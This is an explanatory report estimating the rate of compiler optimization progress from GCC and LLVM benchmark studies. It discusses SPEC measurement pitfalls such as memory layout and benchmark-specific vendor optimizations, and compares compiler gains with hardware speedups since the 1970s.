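Vladimir Makarov, a GCC developer at Red Hat, used to compile the SPEC CPU 2000 programs with successive GCC releases and post the scores. Derek Jones's *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* (2012) analysed the scores for nine releases from 2003 to 2010. Makarov had compiled the suite's twelve integer programs as 32-bit code with all nine releases and as 64-bit code with the last six.

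Jones calculated each score's percentage change from the same program's score under the oldest release, then fitted a line with one slope for all the programs and a separate starting point for each (a mixed-effects model). The slope is the average gain per release, which is close to a yearly rate because the releases came out roughly a year apart. For integer programs it was 0.6% in 32-bit code and 1.4% in 64-bit code, which imply doubling times of about 115 and 50 years.

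These rates are uncertain. The 64-bit slope has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 2% a year, which means a doubling time of 87 to 35 years. Jones also fitted a line to the average score of the twelve programs, which gave nearly the same slope with a standard error less than a third as large. That extra precision is illusory, because averaging hides how much the programs differ. Among the three programs for which Jones prints the full series of scores, gzip (a file compressor) gained 2% over the whole period, vpr (which lays out circuits) gained 5%, and GCC itself gained 11%. Gzip also lost nearly 4% in one upgrade, from GCC 3.4 to 4.0.

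Floating-point programs written in C appear to have sped up much more, by 12% per release in 32-bit code, which would double their speed every six years. But SPEC CPU 2000 has only four such programs, and the standard error is 5 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 22%. In 64-bit code, the same programs gained only 1.4% per release. The 12% gain was therefore probably due to something specific to 32-bit code or to the processor, not a general improvement in GCC.

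Makarov (2009), in *New GCC releases comparison and comparison of GCC4.4 and LLVM2.5 on SPEC2000*, ran the 32-bit tests on a Pentium 4, a processor from 2000, and the 64-bit tests on a much newer Core i7. In the same exchange, LLVM's founder Chris Lattner objected that this changed the processor as well as the switch from 32-bit to 64-bit code. The difference in processors may explain part of the gap between 0.6% and 1.4%. The 32-bit builds also used a setting that tunes code for the Pentium 4. Makarov ran each program only once, while SPEC asks for three runs and uses the middle result.

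Jones concluded that either GCC's new optimizations had made no significant difference or SPEC programs compiled at -O2 and -O3 no longer measured the difference reliably. He thought GCC's developers might already have tuned it well for these programs, or that a mature compiler might have no major improvements left. He also pointed out that -O2 turned on only 91 of the 174 optimization options in GCC 4.5, and -O3 only seven more.

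*GCC-4.5.0 comparison with previous releases* (Makarov, 2010) reported that code compiled with GCC 4.5.0 ran 1–2% faster on average than code compiled with the previous release.

A reader of Jones's post complained that he was "hobbling the compiler" by making it target an old processor, and wanted each release to use the newest instructions it supported. Makarov (2014) later ran a similar test in *The importance of using a fresh version of GCC*, comparing versions 4.2, 4.4 and 4.8 on a recent Intel processor with settings close to the best each version offered. He included 4.2 because it was the last GCC Apple used in OS X, and 4.4 because some commercial Linux distributions still relied on it. Only 4.8 could use link-time optimization, -Ofast and the processor's newest vector instructions.

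Versions 4.2 and 4.8 first appeared a little under six years apart, in 2007 and 2013. These are the gains between them:

| Type of code | Score with GCC 4.2 | Score with GCC 4.8 | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit integer | 3,832 | 4,228 | 10% | about 41 years |
| 64-bit floating-point | 5,001 | 6,040 | 21% | about 21 years |
| 32-bit integer | 3,468 | 4,184 | 21% | about 22 years |
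| 32-bit floating-point | 4,251 | 5,420 | 27% | about 17 years |

So the complaint was partly right. With the best settings, three of the four groups improved at close to Proebsting's rate. The 64-bit integer programs hardly benefited, since their 1.7% a year is within the range of Jones's estimate. But support for newer instructions may account for part of the gain, as in any cross-version test on a recent processor.

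### LLVM from 2010 to 2020

In the main comparison in *On Proebsting's Law*, Arseny Kapoulkine compiled twelve algorithms from his graphics library at -O2 with LLVM 2.7 and LLVM 11. Ten ran faster with the newer compiler and two ran slightly slower. The algorithm that improved most, a quick method of simplifying 3D shapes, went from 61 to 45 milliseconds.

The geometric mean of the twelve speedups is 1.13 over ten and a half years, which implies a doubling time of about 60 years. Proebsting's law predicts a speedup of 1.5 over the same period. Three algorithms account for more than half of the gain. Without them, the average speedup is 7% and the doubling time exceeds a century.

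Even these three somewhat overstate the newer compiler's advantage. When Kapoulkine recompiled them at -O3, LLVM 2.7's code improved more than LLVM 11's, and the speedups shrank from 28–36% to 18–26%. Some of the apparent progress at -O2 was therefore already available in 2010 with -O3.

Kapoulkine suggested rewriting the law to say that compilers double computing power every 50 years, "And The Interval Keeps Growing". The 50-year figure is a fair reading of his numbers, but he compared only one pair of compilers, which gives a single average rate and can't show whether that rate is falling. Compilers might also have more to improve in code less carefully tuned than his.

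### Clang 8 to Clang 20

Academic researchers described a better-controlled test in *Performance Regression in LLVM*, a post on the LLVM project's forum. They compiled eight SPEC CPU 2017 integer programs with seven Clang releases, from version 8 (2019) to version 20 (2025), at -O1, -O2 and -O3. They ran each build five times on an Intel server and took the median. They posted because newer releases sometimes produced slower code.

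The geometric means below summarize their results across the eight programs, with Clang 8 set to 1.

| Clang version | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -O2 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| -O3 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.11 |

At either optimization level, the code became 11% faster in six years, a rate that would double its speed in about 39 years. At -O3, its speed fell twice during that period. Code compiled at -O3 with Clang 18 was on average about 3% slower than code compiled with Clang 16. The Perl interpreter ran fastest at -O3 when compiled with Clang 8, the oldest version in the test.

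Much of the gain came from x264, a video encoder, which sped up by 47% at -O2. The other seven programs sped up by 7% on average, a rate that would double their speed in about 63 years.

The result for -O1 looks much better, with a 30% gain and a doubling time of 16 years, but it is misleading. Two programs, one that transforms XML and one that plays Go, more than doubled in speed between Clang 12 and Clang 14. The posted times and speedups imply that the Go program took about 1,490 seconds when Clang 8 compiled it at -O1, but only about 610 seconds at -O2. By Clang 20, the -O1 time was also about 610 seconds. Clang's developers had apparently added optimizations to -O1 that were already in -O2. That helps people who use -O1, but it isn't new optimization technology. Lopes and Regehr's objection to -O0 as a baseline applies to -O1 too.

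The researchers then used the same seven compilers to build Clang 12 and timed how fast each copy compiled code, repeating each measurement ten times. At ordinary settings, the copy built by LLVM 20 was only 1.7% faster than the one built by LLVM 8. At that rate, doubling the speed would take about 240 years. Clang is a single program, but it is large, many people use it every day, and LLVM's developers have an obvious interest in its speed.

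Replies from LLVM developers help explain how regressions get through. Volunteers do nearly all testing beyond basic correctness checks, and there is no official list of performance tests. One developer warned that developers would not necessarily fix a slowdown on SPEC programs, especially if the fix made other software slower. A Google developer said the company tracks performance continuously, but mainly for the configurations it uses. Sony's test team had just set up a machine to run SPEC CPU 2017 every hour.

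Another reply noted that many of the differences were below 0.5%, small enough that chance variation in code layout could explain them. This weakens the evidence for some individual regressions, but not the overall finding of slow progress, which rests on much larger differences.

### Releases from 2024 to 2026

Recent tests mostly compare neighbouring releases. In May 2026, ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared LLVM 20 and LLVM 22, released about a year apart, on the new SPEC CPU 2026 suite, using Intel, AMD and Nvidia machines. Integer scores were 3.9–6.5% higher with LLVM 22 and floating-point scores 1.5–7.9% higher, depending on the machine and on whether it ran one copy of each program or many.

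Most of the year's integer gain of 3.9–6.5%, a rate that would double speed in 11 to 18 years, came from one program, sealcrypto, which runs queries on encrypted data. It became 63% faster on the Intel machine, 90% faster on the AMD and 129% faster on the Nvidia. The suite for running several copies of integer programs has 14 benchmarks (Li, Jacob and colleagues, 2026, *SPEC CPU2026*). In a geometric mean of 14, a 63% gain in one program raises the overall score by 3.6%, which is nearly all of the Intel machine's improvement. The other 13 programs gained between nothing and 1% on average on each of the three machines.

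ServeTheHome's testers couldn't say which of LLVM's many changes had sped up sealcrypto. They also noted that compilers tend to speed up a SPEC suite most in the period just after its release, so the rate of improvement in the suite's first weeks is a poor guide to the rate over the next decade. Li and colleagues found SPEC CPU 2026 more sensitive to compiler optimizations than its predecessor, which is another reason not to compare these gains directly with those on SPEC CPU 2000 or 2017.

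Other tests of LLVM 22 were less favorable. Phoronix's *LLVM Clang 22 Compiler Performance Largely Unchanged Over Clang 21* (2026) reports little change from Clang 21 across various open-source C and C++ programs on an AMD server. *Investigating LLVM 22 performance regression* (jabraham17, 2026) reports that a small numerical benchmark ran noticeably slower after developers of the programming language Chapel moved from LLVM 20 to LLVM 22.

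*SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) reports that one neural-network workload in the chess engine Stockfish took 77 seconds when compiled with GCC 14 and 49 seconds with GCC 15, with the same settings. When Stockfish uses its small neural network to judge positions, it spends most of its time multiplying 8-bit numbers and adding up the results. Basic x86 instructions do this on 16-bit numbers, so the compiler has to widen the 8-bit ones. Half of the numbers can be negative and half cannot. GCC 14 shifted the non-negative numbers down by 128 so that it could treat both groups alike, then corrected the total. GCC 15 is faster because it just fills the extra bits of the non-negative numbers with zeros.

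The same analysis shows that a difference in default settings can easily be mistaken for an improvement in the compiler. An Othello program ran 8% faster when compiled with GCC 15 than with GCC 14. But the tester had built GCC 15 himself, and his copy defaulted to a different memory-addressing mode from the GCC 14 supplied with his Linux distribution. That mode removed some work that GCC 15 would otherwise have needed more sophisticated optimization to avoid.

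GCC 16, released on April 30, 2026, also appears to produce faster code than GCC 15. Phoronix's *GCC 16 Produces Faster Binaries Than GCC 15* reports better overall performance with the same hardware and flags, but the gain for integer programs was only 0.6% in the unofficial SPEC scores described earlier.

One recent test covers a longer span of GCC releases and finds faster progress. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) compares GCC 5 with GCC 14, released nine years later. At -O3, the code from GCC 14 ran in about 27% less time, making it about 1.37 times as fast, which implies a doubling time of about 20 years. But the test used only one program, which was generated automatically from a set of rewriting rules and may contain redundant work that a human programmer would never write.

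### The rates side by side

All gains in this table are increases in speed, and the doubling times assume a constant rate.

| Compilers | Programs and settings | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 3.2 to 4.5 (2003–2010) | 12 integer programs, 32-bit, -O2 and -O3 | 0.6% per release | about 115 years |
| GCC 4.0 to 4.5 (2005–2010) | 12 integer programs, 64-bit | 1.4% per release | about 50 years |
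| GCC releases up to 4.5 | floating-point C programs, 32-bit | 12% per release, very noisy | about 6 years |
| GCC releases up to 4.5 | floating-point C programs, 64-bit | 1.4% per release | about 50 years |
| GCC 4.2 to 4.8 (2007–2013) | SPEC CPU 2000, near-best settings | 10–27% | 17–41 years |
| LLVM 2.7 to 11 (2010–2020) | 12 algorithms from one library, -O2 | 13% | about 60 years |
| GCC 5 to 14 (2015–2024) | one generated program, -O3 | 37% | about 20 years |
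| Clang 8 to 20 (2019–2025) | 8 integer programs, -O2 or -O3 | 11% | about 39 years |
| Clang 8 to 20 (2019–2025) | compiling with Clang 12, ordinary settings | 1.7% | about 240 years |
| LLVM 20 to 22 (2025–2026) | 14 integer programs | 3.9–6.5% | 11–18 years |
| LLVM 20 to 22 (2025–2026) | the same without sealcrypto | 0–1% | 70 years or more |

The Clang study on eight programs is the best evidence in the table because it has the best combination of repeated runs, real programs and a span of several years. Its doubling time of 39 years is the best single figure to remember. The short doubling times come from four noisy programs, one artificial program, one outlier or special settings. Most of the tests cover integer programs, which had the lower on/off ratios in Scott's test, so they may understate how much compilers have sped up scientific code.

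### What the new compilers cost in build time

Newer compilers take longer to compile code. Kapoulkine's library took 0.62 seconds to build at -O2 with LLVM 2.7 and 1.35 seconds with LLVM 11, which is 2.2 times as long. At -O0 the increase was only 13%, so nearly all of the extra time went into optimization.

In return, his code ran 13% faster. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the program runs between builds. The newer compiler takes 0.73 seconds longer but cuts running time by about 11.5%, so it saves time overall once the library has done about six and a half seconds of work. That is worthwhile for a company that builds a program once and runs it on thousands of machines, but it may not be for a programmer who rebuilds after every small edit.

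GCC's developers made a similar trade. In the test of GCC 5 and GCC 14, compile time rose by about 42% over the nine years. But it rose by 31% even at -O0, where the compiler does little optimizing, so that part of the increase did not go toward making programs faster. UoB-HPC's *RTB*, a University of Bristol project that tracks GCC and LLVM using weekly snapshots, attributes growing compile times partly to the C++ language and its standard library, which expand with each revision.

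Newer compilers don't always take longer to build programs. Makarov found that GCC 4.5 compiled up to 10% faster than earlier releases at -O2, while LLVM 2.7 compiled 15–50% slower than LLVM 2.5 on 64-bit code. LLVM lost part of its early advantage in compile speed as its developers added optimizations.

### What the default settings leave out

Most of these tests use only -O2 or -O3, which leave out three kinds of optimization that can speed up code more than several years of compiler upgrades.

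A compiler normally translates each source file separately, so it can't inline a function from one file into another. Link-time optimization postpones part of the work until all the files are available together. In the thread that followed Makarov's 2010 post, the Google engineer Xinliang David Li calculated that link-time optimization raised the average integer score by only 1.9%. A database program, vortex, gained 17%, while five of the twelve programs became slightly slower.

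Recent results are similar. Link-time optimization made the Othello program 4% faster with GCC 14 and barely affected the database SQLite. This is probably because SQLite's busiest functions are already in a single source file, so the compiler could optimize them together anyway.

The effect of one compiler setting can depend on another, so a test that changes one setting at a time can miss how they combine. Makarov compiled a physics program, wupwise, with a development version of GCC. Link-time optimization cut the program's score by 17% when GCC had to follow the strict rules for fractional arithmetic, but raised it by 57% when GCC was allowed to reorder the arithmetic.

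**Profile-guided optimization** is another name for the feedback-directed optimization that SPEC allows in peak scores. The compiler uses the record of the training run to decide which calls to inline and how to arrange the code so that the processor can usually continue without jumping. *From Profiling to Optimization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains on real applications are often 5–30%.

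With profile-guided optimization, the seven copies of Clang 12 ran 9–15% faster than the ordinary builds when counters inserted into the program recorded exact profiles. AutoFDO, a method with lower overhead that samples the running program using the processor's own counters, gave gains of 6–10%. The copy that LLVM 8 (2019) built with a profile was faster than the copy that LLVM 20 (2025) built without one.

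The gains from profile-guided optimization are large, but they haven't grown much. With exact records, the benefit was 14% for LLVM 10 and 15% for LLVM 20. The figure for LLVM 8 was lower, but the researchers suspect it was faulty. AutoFDO's benefit fell from 10% with LLVM 8 to 6% with LLVM 18, then recovered to 7% with LLVM 20. The researchers suspect newer LLVM versions preserve less of the information AutoFDO needs to match its samples to the source code. Turning on profile-guided optimization is therefore closer to a one-time gain than to an increase in the yearly rate of improvement.

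The profile in this test came from the first 100 commands of the same kind of build that the researchers then timed, so the training data was nearly ideal. Makarov worried that unrepresentative training data could mislead the compiler. A reply in the same 2010 thread cited several studies in which even poor training runs captured most of the benefit. Both writers agreed that few programmers used the technique because it was inconvenient.

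By default, GCC and Clang produce x86 code that also runs on the oldest 64-bit x86 processors, which lack many newer instructions. The flag -march=native lets the compiler use every instruction supported by the machine it runs on. With GCC 14, the flag reduced Stockfish's total time from 196 seconds to 105 on a recent Intel processor. It also reduced the time taken by cactus, an Einstein-equation solver, by about a fifth, according to *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (FP Rate)* (2026).

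Most of Stockfish's gain comes from an instruction that multiplies and adds 8-bit numbers in one step, without widening them first. With this flag, code compiled by GCC 14 finished one neural-network workload in 32 seconds, while code compiled by GCC 15 at -O3 alone took 49 seconds. The flag made SQLite slightly slower.

Unlike the benefit of a profile, this gain can recur, because chipmakers keep adding instructions. But it is hard to say how much of it is due to the compiler, because it required both the new instruction and GCC's ability to generate that instruction from Stockfish's portable source code.

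## How can benchmarks mislead about compiler progress?

If compilers make programs only 1–2% faster each year, a measurement error of a few percent can hide several years of progress or create the appearance of it.

### Optimizations aimed at one program

The first SPEC suite, released in 1989, included matrix300, a small Fortran program that multiplies 300-by-300 matrices. Some vendors made it five to ten times faster with KAP, the preprocessor that Digital later used for the floating-point scores in Scott's test.

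The main technique was blocking. The program uses every number in the second matrix to calculate one row of the product. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory, but the caches of the time couldn't hold all 90,000 numbers. When the program began the next row, the start of the matrix was no longer in the cache, so the processor had to fetch it from main memory again. Over 300 rows, that is 27 million fetches, counting each number separately.

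A compiler that uses blocking divides the matrix into small squares, say 30 by 30, and finishes all the work that needs one square before starting on the next. The square stays in the cache throughout, so the processor fetches each of its numbers only once. The processor has to fetch parts of the other two matrices several times, but the program does the same arithmetic with about 1.9 million fetches in total, one-fourteenth as many as without blocking.

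*The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, compares two compilers on one IBM workstation. The enhanced compiler scored much higher on matrix300 and nasa7, two programs dominated by matrix operations, and it needed special flags for both.

Blocking speeds up a lot of scientific software, but one small program, matrix300, had too much influence on the average. The 1989 suite had six floating-point programs, so making one of them ten times faster raised their geometric mean by 47%, which is ten years of progress at Proebsting's rate. SPEC left matrix300 out of its 1992 suite, which is the main reason the floating-point score of IBM's fastest machine dropped from 160.9 on the old suite to 93.6 on the new one. SPEC also introduced baseline reporting rules for the 1992 suite to limit what it called "esoteric compiler technology".

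Later suites had similar cases, including art, an image-recognition program in CPU 2000, and libquantum, a quantum computer simulator in CPU 2006. Both programs store their data as a long list of records, but their busiest loops use only part of each record. Vendors added a transformation to their compilers that stores each field in a separate array, so the processor no longer loads data it doesn't need. Some compilers also divided libquantum's loops among several processor cores. As ServeTheHome notes, each generation of SPEC CPU tends to have one program that compilers make far faster, and in CPU 2026 it appears to be sealcrypto.

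An outlier of this kind can be a real advance. In the test of Clang 8 to Clang 20, x264's large gain at -O2 pulled the mean up to 11%. The median program gained only 5%, which implies a doubling time of about 85 years, compared with 39 for the mean. The mean is the better guide if the optimization that helped x264 also helps much other software; otherwise the median is. A benchmark suite can't settle this, because the answer depends on programs outside it.

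SPEC has ruled against a recent Intel compiler optimization after finding that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up xalancbmk, a program in CPU 2017 that transforms XML documents. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reports that more than 2,500 published results now carry a note about this, while Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2,600 Intel CPU benchmarks* puts the number above 2,600. ServeTheHome made a rough estimate, from two different servers, that the optimization had raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage. A 5% gain would equal nearly three years of progress at the rate of the Clang test.

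Intel had already removed the optimization from a later release. In ServeTheHome's comparison, the server with the later compiler and a faster processor scored higher on nine of the ten programs, but much lower on xalancbmk. Optimizations like this one make compiler progress look too fast when vendors add them and too slow when vendors remove them.

### Where the code sits in memory

A program's speed also depends on where its code and data are in memory. Processors load code into the cache in fixed-size blocks, and a short loop that fits inside one block can run faster than the same loop spread across two. Almost any change to a compiler moves code around. So does changing the link order, the order in which the linker joins separately compiled files into the finished program.

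In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009), Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues measured how much memory layout can affect a measured speedup. They compiled the twelve C programs in SPEC CPU 2006 with GCC at -O2 and -O3, and calculated how much faster the -O3 versions ran. They repeated the comparison with 33 different link orders, most of them random. In a second experiment, they added unused text to the environment variables, which are settings that Unix passes to every program. The added text moved the stack, where functions keep their local variables, because the environment sits next to it in memory.

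These are some of the widest ranges they found. A figure below 1 means that -O3 made the program slower.

| Program | What changed | Lowest speed of -O3 relative to -O2 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| perlbench (Perl interpreter) | Link order | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| perlbench | Environment size | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| lbm (fluid simulation) | Environment size | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| bzip2 (file compressor), on a simulated processor | Link order | 0.8 | 1.1 |

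Running a program several times doesn't remove this error, because each run uses the same layout. Mytkowicz and colleagues ran each version five times, and the runs agreed closely. In the Clang test, variation between runs was also negligible for seven of the eight programs, but this shows only that the results were repeatable for those particular layouts.

Most programs were less sensitive than those in the table. For the median program, link order moved the result by 2 percentage points on an Intel Core 2 and by 8 on a Pentium 4. Makarov ran his 32-bit GCC tests on a Pentium 4, where Jones found a gain of only 0.6% per release.

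Averaging over a suite of programs does not fully remove the effect of layout. Mytkowicz and colleagues calculated the average -O3 speedup of all twelve programs in 66 setups, and it varied by 7%, or about four years of progress at the rate of the Clang test. If layout could shift the Clang result by 3.5% either way, the doubling time could be anywhere from about 30 to 58 years.

A program's layout in memory is equally likely to favour the old compiler or the new one. The resulting error doesn't grow with the time between releases, so it matters much less when comparing compilers released ten years apart than one year apart.

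Measurement error makes published claims too large, because people tend to keep and publish changes that seem to help, including some that were only lucky. Mytkowicz and colleagues reviewed 133 conference papers, 88 of which had an experimental evaluation. The median reported speedup was 10%, and none of the papers dealt adequately with this kind of error. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (Kalibera and Jones, 2020) found that 65 of 122 papers reported a change in speed as a ratio of running times, but almost none mentioned the uncertainty in that ratio. Adding up published speedups would therefore overstate progress.

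### Randomizing the layout

One remedy is to test many layouts and average the results. Mytkowicz and colleagues combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes and estimated that -O3 made perlbench 0.7% faster, plus or minus 0.3 points. With a single unlucky layout, they could have measured an 8% slowdown.

*STABILIZER* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2013) described a more thorough method. Its tool, Stabilizer, moves a program's functions and stack to new random positions every half second while the program runs, and also scatters the data the program allocates. Each run then consists of many short stretches with different layouts, so lucky and unlucky layouts tend to cancel out. The run times also roughly follow a bell curve, which makes standard statistical tests valid. Stabilizer slowed the median program by 6.7%, but the slowdown affects both versions in a comparison.

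Curtsinger and Berger used Stabilizer to test LLVM 3.1 on 18 programs from SPEC CPU 2006, with 30 runs of each version. Moving from -O2 to -O3 changed the speed of nine programs by a statistically significant amount, and three of those became slower. Over the whole suite, the p-value was 0.264, so if -O3 had no average effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four. The researchers concluded that the effect of -O3 over -O2 was indistinguishable from random noise.

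This doesn't show that -O3 has no effect. The test for the whole suite compares the average gain with the differences among programs, so a setting that speeds up some programs and slows others can easily fail it. Even the step from -O1 to -O2, which significantly changed the speed of 17 of the 18 programs, had a p-value of 0.09 across the suite, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

In the abstract of his 2019 Strange Loop talk, Berger went further and wrote that "compiler optimizations have run out of steam". The experiment can't support that claim, because it compared two settings of one LLVM release. The difference between -O2 and -O3 shows what a few extra optimizations add, while progress over time depends mostly on improvements to the optimizations in -O2.

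### The choice of programs

Most of the tests use C and Fortran programs. Eleven of the twelve integer programs in Jones's analysis are in C, and the twelfth is in C++. Stabilizer couldn't handle C++ exceptions, a way of reporting errors, so Curtsinger and Berger left out five C++ programs. None of the cross-version results in the previous section come from Rust or JavaScript programs.

Benchmarks made of old mathematical code could make compiler progress look too small, because C++ and Rust programs rely heavily on the compiler to remove the overhead of abstractions. A reader of *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* objected that people care more about how well a compiler handles C++ templates than about "crusty old single-page mathematical benchmark code". JavaScript is a more extreme case, because the major browsers only began compiling it to machine code around 2008.

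Three of the eight programs in the Clang test are in C++. At -O2, they gained only 3% on average between Clang 8 and Clang 20, while the five C programs gained 16%, or 10% without x264. Three programs are too few to generalize from, though, and the testers compiled them as C++03, a version of the language from 2003. Newer C++ code may have gained more.

Hand-tuned programs such as Kapoulkine's library leave compilers less to improve, which can also make progress look too small. But a benchmark that leaves out the real program's hand-tuning can make progress look too large. As ServeTheHome notes, SPEC's source code contains no instructions written for a particular processor. The versions of x264 and Stockfish that people use have hand-written vector code in their busiest loops. When a newer compiler vectorizes those loops in the SPEC versions, the scores rise, but most users of x264 and Stockfish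 gain little. The improvement still helps similar programs that nobody has tuned by hand.

The speedup from a compiler flag can depend on the program's input as well as the program. The -march=native flag more than halved Stockfish's time on its neural-network workloads, but according to *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)*, it saved only four seconds out of 47 on the workload that judges positions with hand-written rules. A suite with only one of these kinds of workload would give a misleading picture of the flag's effect on Stockfish.

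### What a sound long-run test would need

A sound test would compile a fixed set of programs with every major release of a compiler over 15 or 20 years and run them on several machines. A fixed set is useful even after its programs become dated. In the discussion of *Performance Regression in LLVM*, a Google developer pointed out that his company's workloads keep changing, which can hide slowdowns caused by the compiler.

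For each release, the testers would need to compile every program twice, once at plain -O2 to measure what most users gain by upgrading, and once with the release's best settings to measure what the compiler can do. They would also need to randomize the layout, and report the uncertainty and each program's result along with the average.

Randomizing the layout has become easier. Collingbourne (2024) added an option to LLVM's linker that inserts random padding between pieces of a program. The *RFC* (request for comments) that proposed it suggests linking both versions with the same random seed, timing them, repeating this with other seeds and averaging the differences. LLVM's *Add lld benchmarking script* automates a similar test for changes to the linker itself. It also varies the environment size and alternates runs of the old and new versions, so a gradual change in the machine, such as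 rising temperature, affects both about equally. Because the linker adds the padding, testers could probably use one modern linker on the output of every compiler release. Berger says Stabilizer was built on a very old version of LLVM and isn't directly usable.

Running time is another obstacle. A representative run of SPEC CPU 2026 takes more than 24 hours, according to ServeTheHome. Testing seven releases at two settings and 20 random layouts would take 280 runs, or over nine months on each machine. Testers can use smaller inputs, as Mytkowicz and colleagues did, but their slowest program still took 12 days.

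Compatibility is a harder problem, because every release has to support the same processor and compile the same source code. The oldest compiler therefore limits the whole test. The Clang researchers used a server processor from 2016, which was older than every release they tested. This treated the releases equally, but the newer ones couldn't use instructions introduced after 2016. Programs that an old compiler accepts can't use newer language features, so they are the least likely to show gains on modern C++. Jones told his critics that measuring how well GCC uses new processors would be complicated, because testers would need several generations of hardware and have to compile for older processors on each one to separate the compiler's contribution from the processor's.

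Testers could link shorter comparisons instead of using a single fixed suite, as statisticians do with price indexes when the goods people buy change. They could compare the 2005 and 2015 compilers on one suite, compare the 2015 and 2025 compilers on a newer one, and multiply the two speedups. Each suite would then be appropriate for the compilers of its decade. However, the errors in the two comparisons would combine, and the result would no longer describe how much faster any one program had become.

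## How do compiler gains compare with hardware gains?

In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott compared compiler gains of about 3–4% a year with hardware gains of 60%. Over 25 years, Proebsting's law implies that compilers make a program about 2.5 times faster, while Scott estimated that hardware makes it almost 80,000 times faster. He concluded that if speed were the only goal, compiler researchers would never catch up with hardware designers.

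The figure of 80,000 matches growth of 60% a year over 24 years, so Scott seems to have assumed that hardware had always improved at that rate. It hadn't, and its improvement slowed sharply soon after he wrote.

### Transistors and speed

Scott attributed the 60% to Moore's law, but strictly speaking that law describes the number of transistors on a chip. According to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), the number has doubled about every two years for more than half a century, or 41% a year. Scott had in mind the growth in the computing capacity of computers, which doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009, or 59% a year.

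Doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't automatically make programs run faster. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, explains how chipmakers used to turn transistors into speed. Each generation of chips had smaller transistors that switched faster, so the clock rate, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose by about 40%. Designers also used the extra transistors to build more elaborate processors. As a rule of thumb, speed grows with the square root of the number of transistors used this way, so doubling them gave another 41%. Together, these gains made an unchanged program run about twice as fast on each new generation (1.4 × 1.41 ≈ 2).

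Clock rates rose almost 40% a year from 1986 to 2003 and have risen less than 2% a year since, according to the opening chapter of John Hennessy and David Patterson's standard textbook, *Computer Architecture* (sixth edition, 2019). The earlier growth depended on Dennard scaling, in which transistors used less power as they shrank, so the power per square millimetre of chip stayed constant. Dennard scaling ended around 2004. Power consumption is the main reason that clock rates stalled, according to the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

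Chipmakers kept adding transistors after 2004, but more slowly than Moore's law predicts. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), from the seventh edition of Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis's textbook (2025), compares Apple's M2 processor of 2022 with an Intel chip from the 2010 edition. The Intel chip had 1.17 billion transistors. Doubling every two years would have produced about 106 billion by 2022, but the M2 has 20 billion. That is a doubling roughly every three years, though a larger chip than the M2 would give a shorter doubling time.

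### How fast a single program has sped up

Both editions of the textbook plot the SPEC integer scores of leading processors since 1978. The scores mostly reflect single-thread speed, which is how fast one processor core runs a single sequence of instructions.

| Period | Yearly growth, sixth edition | Yearly growth, seventh edition | Doubling time, seventh edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 to mid-1980s | 22% | 25% | about 3 years |
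| 1986–2003 | 52% | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | under 12% | about 6 years |
| Since 2015 | 3.5% | 9% | 8 years |

The editions' figures differ most for the period since 2015. The sixth edition's figure was based on only a few years of results, with too few from SPEC CPU 2017 to plot. A rate calculated from so short a period can easily be wrong, as can one calculated from neighbouring compiler releases, so the 9% is the better estimate.

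At the seventh edition's rates, hardware became about 5,000 times faster in the 25 years before Scott's report, a sixteenth of his figure. The textbook's chart shows processors taking about 45 years, from 1978 to the early 2020s, to become 90,000 times faster. Scott's point still holds, because a 5,000-fold gain from hardware is far larger than a 2.5-fold gain from compilers.

Two independent analyses of SPEC results also found a slowdown. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) used 5,052 results from 715 processor models. It estimated that integer speed grew 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, or 52% a year, and 4.6-fold over the next eight years, or 21% a year. These rates nearly match the textbook's, although the author drew the trend line by eye. Floating-point speed grew 64% a year in the earlier period, so Scott's 60% was a fair description of the late 1990s.

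Derek Jones's Shape of Code post *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fits a separate trend to the results from each version of the SPEC integer suite. Performance grew about 26% a year on the 1992 and 1995 suites, 14% on the next two, and 10.5% on SPEC CPU 2017. The average desktop computer became ten times faster in the ten years after 1992, and took another twenty years to become ten times faster again.

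That total, just over 100 times for the average desktop, is much lower than the factor of nearly 2,000 that comes from compounding the textbook's seventh-edition rates from 1992 to 2025. This is partly because the textbook follows the fastest machines, while Jones's trends include every kind of result. For recent years the estimates are close, at 9% and 10.5%. SPEC CPU 2026 is only a few months old, so it can't yet provide a long-run rate.

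### Parallel hardware and accelerators

When chipmakers could no longer raise clock rates, they put several processor cores on each chip. An ordinary program uses only one of them unless someone divides its work into parts that can run at the same time. Amdahl's law limits the resulting speedup. If 10% of a task has to run in sequence, even an unlimited number of cores can make it at most ten times faster, because that 10% still takes as long as before.

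Programs that spend nearly all their time on regular arithmetic can benefit much more from newer hardware. According to the textbook's seventh edition, an $800 phone now performs as well as the world's fastest computer of 2000, which cost more than $100 million. That computer had thousands of processors, and single-thread speed rose only about 70-fold over those 25 years at the textbook's rates, so most of the phone's performance must come from hardware that works on many numbers at once.

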